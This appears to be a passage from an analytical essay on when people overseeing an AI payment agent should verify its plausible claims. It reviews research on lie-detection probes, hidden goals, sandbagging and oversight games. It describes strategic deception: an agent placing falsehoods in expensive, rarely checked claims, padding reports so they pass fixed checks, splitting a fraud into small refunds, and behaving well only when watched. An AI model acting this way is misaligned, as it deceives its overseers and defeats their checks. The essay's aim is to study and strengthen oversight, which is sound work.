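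A reliabilist can reply that the engineer should use the agent's record on recently changed rules instead. But every process belongs to many categories with different success rates, and philosophers disagree about which category should count. They call this the generality problem. In practice, narrower categories also contain fewer checked cases, and even a perfect record on five checked claims about new rules would be weak evidence.

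Probe scores, written reasoning and stated confidence are most useful here because they can differ from one claim to the next, while the agent's training and audit results are the same for every claim. A low confidence score on the agent's claim about the new bank's refunds could give the engineer reason to doubt it, even if the agent's overall record were excellent. How far to trust the score still depends on how well such scores have done on average, but the engineer has at least learned something about this particular claim.

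### Two frameworks for trustworthy sources

Frameworks published in 2026 differ over whether to assess the source or the particular act of relying on it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) mostly assess the source. They want an AI system to have demonstrated competence in its field, to provide an audit trail that would let someone disprove its claims, and to behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would. They also want supporting institutions and technology, including verifiable credentials for AI agents and protected collections of knowledge that people have vetted.

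*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* assesses trustworthiness for one user relying on one output. To be trustworthy, the system must show the user the limits of its competence, let the user inspect and challenge the basis for the output, and treat the user as someone whose knowledge counts. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another.

Legal research tools that cite sources show the difference. The paper describes an evaluation in which such tools gave false or unsupported responses to between 17% and 33% of queries, sometimes citing a real case that didn't support the claim. The citations provided an audit trail of sorts, but a lawyer had to do substantial legal work to discover that they didn't support the response. A link from "refunds unchanged" to a test log has the same weakness if the engineer can't easily tell whether the test included any refunds.

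The condition about respecting users affects what an overseer finds out, as well as how fairly users are treated. In another study the paper discusses, five models gave more complete medical guidance when the same case appeared to come from a physician rather than a patient. Similarly, an agent that mistook the engineer for a manager might leave a technical problem out of its report.

The second framework is closer to the engineer's decision, which is about one report. But it offers principles without a way to measure whether a system meets them, and it assumes the system is accurate. The engineer would still need the competence tests that Marchal and colleagues call for.

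### Claims about facts and claims about inner states

Some of the agent's most important claims are about itself, for example that it is unsure or has no hidden aim. *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that people treat such claims inconsistently. They accept what AI systems report about history or law, and they treat "I'm uncertain about this" as useful information, but they dismiss "I find this problem interesting" without considering it. The usual justification is that the model learned such phrases from human writing, which is also how it learned history.

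The strongest reply is that the model's access to history differs from its access to its own states. Historians examined the evidence and wrote down what they found, and the model trained on their work. The model's descriptions of its own states have no similar connection to those states, because the texts it learned from describe human experience. The paper answers that people trust AI systems about history mainly because they can check the answers, and that other people have no independent access to the evidence behind human reports of pain either.

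The reply works for claims about conscious experience, since there is no agreed way to check them, but it doesn't justify dismissing every claim a model makes about itself. Cooney's team had trained hidden goals into their models, so Hollinsworth and colleagues could measure how accurately the models described those goals. Likewise, an engineer with the logs can check a model's claim that it ran the refunds. For an overseer, the useful distinction is therefore whether anyone can check a self-report.

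*The Inconsistency Critique* also recommends initially giving equal weight to an AI's affirmations and denials of inner states, since training could have produced either. This is reasonable for claims about consciousness, but a mistake for claims about hidden goals or skipped tests. Almost any agent would deny having a hidden goal, whether or not it had one, so the denial is weak evidence. An agent without a hidden goal would rarely confess to one, so a confession deserves more attention, unless training rewarded confessions indiscriminately.

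### Who interprets the evidence?

An overseer who uses this evidence to avoid relying on plausibility still has to interpret it, and may do so by judging what seems plausible. Young compared three reasonable methods of classifying whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges an influence. Across his 10,276 cases, the estimated rate of acknowledgment varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on the method. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

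Tests of lie detectors also depend on interpretation. When their probe scored 63% on the model trained to do badly at math, Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the probe was working and that the model didn't necessarily believe it had that goal in the conversations they tested. The score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behavior, which gives their argument some support. They may well be right, but a score of 99% probably wouldn't have prompted the same investigation. Cooney and colleagues identify a deeper circularity, since researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they have already identified by other means. These researchers had mostly identified lies from the models' written reasoning, which partly explains why another AI reading that reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars.

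Marchal and colleagues write that if AI systems come to know more than people in some field, evaluators will have to judge the process instead of the answer, by qualities "such as plausibility, testability, and the internal consistency of the reasoning." A system that says what people would believe could produce reasoning that is plausible and consistent but false, and of these qualities only testability gives the overseer a way to find that out.

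The evidence still has some value despite the regress. A judgment about a detector can cover thousands of claims, so people can make it more carefully than a judgment about each claim. They can also make part of it without judging what is plausible. The engineer could tell the agent to misreport 50 known results, mix those statements with true ones, and count how many the probe catches. But the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did well on lies that models were instructed to tell and much worse on lies that came from training. Even if the probe caught all 50, the engineer would have to judge whether it would also catch a false "behavior unchanged" that the agent hadn't been told to report.

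## When is a plausible claim good enough to act on without checking?

The engineer will have some doubt about "behavior unchanged" no matter how much they learn about the payment agent, and they still have to decide whether to switch customers to the new program, check further, or keep the old one. The right choice depends on both how likely the claim is to be true and how bad a mistake would be.

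Let P be the probability that the claim is true, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and C the cost of a check that would prevent that loss. Acting without the check loses (1 − P)L on average, so the check pays when

(1 − P)L > C

The engineer who found "behavior unchanged" plausible ended up with a 0.94 probability that the claim was true. Suppose a check costs $100. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the expected loss from accepting the claim without checking is $60, so the engineer should accept it. If a mistake would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $6,000, so the engineer should check. The two options break even when a mistake would cost about $1,667.

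The skeptical colleague read the same report and arrived at P = 0.17, so checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $120. The two would act differently only when a mistake would cost between $120 and $1,667. Above that range both should check, even though one finds the claim very plausible.

### When a check isn't worth buying

Suppose the agent also sorts 1,000 old bug reports by topic. A misfiled report wastes about $2 of somebody's time, and checking one costs $1. If the agent is right 94% of the time, checking everything would cost $1,000 to prevent $120 of losses. Checking them all would be worthwhile only if the agent misfiled more than half, and the engineer could rule that out by reading a few.

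A check is also worthless if no result would change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was better in 32 scenarios, and testing was better in 42. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it.

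The simple rule assumes that the check is perfect and that the engineer loses nothing by holding back a faulty program. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes imperfect checks when not acting also has a cost. Suppose keeping the old program costs $5,000, and the $100 check gives the right answer 90% of the time. A pass would lower the chance that the claim "behavior unchanged" is false from 6% to 0.7%, and a fail would raise it to 36%. If a mistake would cost less than about $13,700, the engineer should switch even after a fail. If it would cost more than about $710,000, the engineer should keep the old program even after a pass. With its price included, the check is worth running only if a mistake would cost between about $15,600 and $693,000, and above that range the engineer needs a better check.

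### Falsehoods where checks are rare

A strategic speaker can choose which claims to falsify. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 claims, and an audit suggests that 1% are false. A mistake would cost $100 on any of 990 claims and $100,000 on any of the other ten. Checking one of those ten costs $2,000 because the engineer has to involve the bank.

If errors fall at random, each expensive claim has an expected loss of $1,000, which is less than the cost of a check. The engineer would accept all 1,000 claims and expect to lose about $11,000. But if the agent puts its ten falsehoods in the ten expensive claims, the error rate is still 1% and the company loses $1 million. Checking those ten would have cost $20,000. The engineer wrongly used the average error rate as 1 − P for every claim.

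Tax returns show a similar pattern among people. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that US taxpayers report wages, which employers also report to the government, with 99% accuracy, while the net misreporting rate is about 55% for income that others report little or not at all. The IRS, the US tax agency, also finds that compliance is higher when third parties report the income, and higher still when they withhold the tax too. Some of the difference is probably honest error, since a small business's income is harder to work out than a salary. Even so, an auditor who assumed the same error rate for both kinds of income would badly misjudge each.

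How often a speaker lies may also depend on how often the overseer checks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. If the auditor never checks, the solver gains by giving persuasive wrong answers. If the auditor always checks, the solver behaves well, so the checks find nothing and the auditor has a reason to stop. Neither policy is stable as long as the solver gains from unchecked bluffs and catching a bluff is worth the effort of checking.

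In the simplest version of the game, the solver bluffs just often enough for the auditor to break even on checking. This happens when (1 − P)L = C, where 1 − P is the chance that a claim is false, L is the value of catching a false claim, and C is the cost of a check. If a check costs $100, one claim in ten is false when L is $1,000, and one in 1,000 when L is $100,000. Heavier penalties for bluffing let the auditor check less often but don't change these rates. A cheaper check makes the solver bluff less often.

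Training is not guaranteed to settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards as the two models changed. In their experiments with a small model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. The game applies only to systems whose behavior changes in response to checks, for instance because developers use the results in training.

If the payment agent does respond, a clean record earned under frequent checks is a poor guide to P after the checks stop. The engineer should therefore keep checking some claims at random, including low-stakes ones. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

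### Small risks that add up

Suppose the engineer accepts 50 claims without checking them, each with an expected loss of $60. The total expected loss is $3,000, which may be reasonable to accept because checking each claim separately at $100 would cost $5,000. But if one replay of last month's payments would test all 50 claims for $500, accepting them unchecked is a mistake. The replay costs too much to justify for any single claim, but running it for all 50 would save $2,500.

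Claims that are each plausible enough to accept alone may not be plausible enough to accept together. If the 50 claims are independent and each has a 94% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 4.5%. An engineer who needs all of them to be true should check much more. A strategic speaker could exploit a claim-by-claim rule by splitting a $100,000 fraud into 100 false refunds of $1,000, each too small to be worth checking.

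Checking a fixed number of claims gives less assurance about a long report than a short one. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a reviewer who can check only five claims per report. Half of the reports are sound, and the other half contain two false claims each. The reviewer misses both false claims 22% of the time in a flawed report with ten claims, and 88% of the time in one with 80. A report that passes the check therefore has an 82% chance of being sound if it has ten claims, but only 53% if it has 80. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the reviewer has to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80.

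If accepting a sound report gains V and accepting a flawed one loses L, the reviewer should accept a report only when its chance of being sound is at least L/(V + L). When a flawed report does three times as much harm as a sound one does good, that threshold is 75%. The short report would meet it after five successful checks, and the long one would not. An agent could get a flawed report past a fixed number of checks by padding it with true statements. To prevent this, the engineer can check more of a long report or ask for a shorter one.

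### Whose loss counts?

The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and check the result. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, but the employer has more to lose from a failure.

In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 2 and the employer's by 30% of that, or 0.6. The worker is too bad at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. On average, the worker gets 2.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating, and so delegates. The employer then gets 4.9, but would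 get 6.9 if the worker did the task by hand.

In this model, a small increase in the cost of effort, from just under 1.4 to just over it, switches the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rose from 65% to 70%, a worker whose effort costs 1 would switch from doing the task by hand to delegating it. The employer's value would then fall from 7.2 to 6.2, because the AI would still be worse at the task than the worker.

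Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data using one clinician who read X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases when working alone, and on 15 when working with an AI, which took about a third less time. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so the example doesn't confirm the model. The model suggests rewarding workers for checking, as a remedy, when the employer can observe it.

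*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies for using AI. People can use its output as a prompt for their own reasoning, develop an answer jointly with it, audit its output before using it, accept its output by default, or switch among these according to the stakes. Their choice changes with their trust in the system, the errors they notice and the effort of checking. People who mainly want to produce more and rarely notice errors tend to end up accepting output by default.

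Hila argues that this can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two teams use each other's code. When a team checks its AI's claims, it spends $3,000 and prevents $2,000 of losses for each team.

| | Other team checks | Other team doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Your team checks** | You gain $1,000 | You lose $1,000 |
| **Your team doesn't check** | You gain $2,000 | You gain nothing |

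Whatever the other team does, your team is $1,000 better off not checking. But if both teams reason this way, neither checks, and each misses the $1,000 it would have gained if both had checked. Each team applied the rule for checking correctly to its own losses but left out the other team's. When both teams' losses are counted, each check costs $3,000 and prevents $4,000 of losses.

Hila expects careful users to fall behind faster ones over time and feel forced to copy them. Errors then spread, and people get worse at noticing them. Small groups can prevent this by agreeing on standards, while larger ones need institutions that require disclosure, audit the work and penalize careless use.

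This argument is theoretical, without data, and it depends on who is harmed by mistakes. A company that bears the full cost of its faulty refunds has a reason to check, regardless of what its competitors do. The argument is more convincing for shared software, where one team's mistake can affect thousands of users who had no part in the decision.

### How much checking can people do?

Even when a claim is worth checking, somebody needs time to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer with AI. The company roughly reached its target ten months later, but the load on each reviewer also doubled. Within months of the company setting the target, automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews did, and more of the remaining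 human reviews were approvals without any comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps closer human review wouldn't have prevented much, or automated reviews made up for the lack of it. But developers reverse only the faults they notice, so the flat rate is weak evidence about errors that look plausible.

The pattern is less clear in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how people treat AI-written code.

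When time is short, C should include the value of whatever else the engineer could check in that time. Suppose the engineer has three hours left. Replaying payments takes two hours and would prevent an expected loss of $6,000. Calling the bank takes one hour and would prevent $2,000, and reading the rounding code takes ten hours and would prevent $5,000. Each check might save more than the engineer's wages for doing it, but the engineer should do the first two and find someone else to read the code.

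Overseers need more than time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be available. An engineer who finds a refund error but can't delay the launch has spent time on a check that prevents no harm.

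Gaube and colleagues turned these conditions into a template and tried it in four fields. Applying it to the hiring example showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore help people find gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that filling them in this way reduces errors.

Overseeing agents may also make people worse at overseeing them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue," in which users who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention to them. People also lose skills they no longer practice. If developers treat careless approvals as signs of success, training for approval could favor plausible errors even more.

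Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions in batches, and rotate between tasks. They also suggest that employers plant known errors to test reviewers' attention, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. These proposals are sensible, and batch review fits the earlier example of one replay that tests 50 claims, but their position paper doesn't test them on AI agents. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that slow them down.

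### Which claims to check

The table applies the rule to claims the payment agent might make, along with one from mathematics.

| Claim | Stakes | Ease of checking | Speaker's incentives | Role of plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This old bug report is about refunds" | Very low | Easy for one, slow for 1,000 | Nothing to gain from an error | Suffices |
| "The program is ready for a trial on 1% of payments" | Low if the engineer can switch back | Easy: run the trial | Rewarded for finished work | Suffices |
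| "The old program has rounded some refunds incorrectly for years" | High | Easy: recalculate ten refunds | Little to gain from inventing it | Should trigger a check, because the claim sounds wrong but may be true |
| "Refunds work," before a full switch | High | Easy: replay last month's payments | Rewarded for finished work | Should trigger a check, however likely the claim seems |
| "This $1,000 refund is legitimate," made 100 times | Low for each, high together | Easy as a batch | Could gain by splitting up a fraud | Should trigger a check of the batch |
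| "I ran every test" | Moderate to high | Easy: read the logs | Rewarded for approval | Should carry little weight |
| "The company can safely delete its old records" | Very high, and permanent | Hard | Unknown | Should carry little weight |
| A surprising theorem whose proof Lean accepts | Any | Easy for an expert if the formal statement is short | Hardly matter | Should carry little weight |

### What if the engineer doesn't know the numbers?

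One objection is that real overseers don't know P, L or C. The engineer's 0.94 came from guesses about the prior and the level of trust, and P is even harder to estimate when the speaker is strategic.

A rough range is often enough. Suppose the engineer knows only that P is between 0.80 and 0.99 and that a check costs between $50 and $200. Whatever the exact values, the engineer should accept the claim if a mistake would cost less than $250 and check it if a mistake would cost more than $20,000. So checking is still the right decision when a mistake would cost $100,000. Accepting the claim when a mistake would cost $1,000 could be wrong, because if P were 0.80, the expected loss would be $200, compared with $100 for the original check. But that wrong decision would cost the engineer only about $100 on average.

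Some conclusions don't depend on P. If checking a claim would be more trouble than a mistake, the engineer shouldn't check it, even if the claim is certainly false. When the stakes are high, doubt about the speaker's honesty can only strengthen the case for checking, because it lowers P. And if two claims are equally likely to be false and equally easy to check, the engineer should start with the one that would do more damage if false.

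A rough estimate of the error rate isn't enough when a mistake would be enormous, checking is expensive and errors are very rare. Suppose a mistake would cost $10 million and a check costs $5,000. The check pays if the chance of an error is one in 1,000, but not if it is one in 10,000. Even 300 random checks without an error wouldn't show which rate is right. Comparing the expected loss with the cost of checking also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a smaller loss that is certain, which is wrong if the huge loss would bankrupt the company.

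In such cases, reducing L is usually easier than estimating P. The company can copy the old transaction records before the agent deletes them. It can also move 1% of its payments to the new program first, which might cut a $100,000 loss to about $1,000. The engineer will learn something about refunds from this trial only if the 1% includes the unusual ones and somebody checks that the money arrived.
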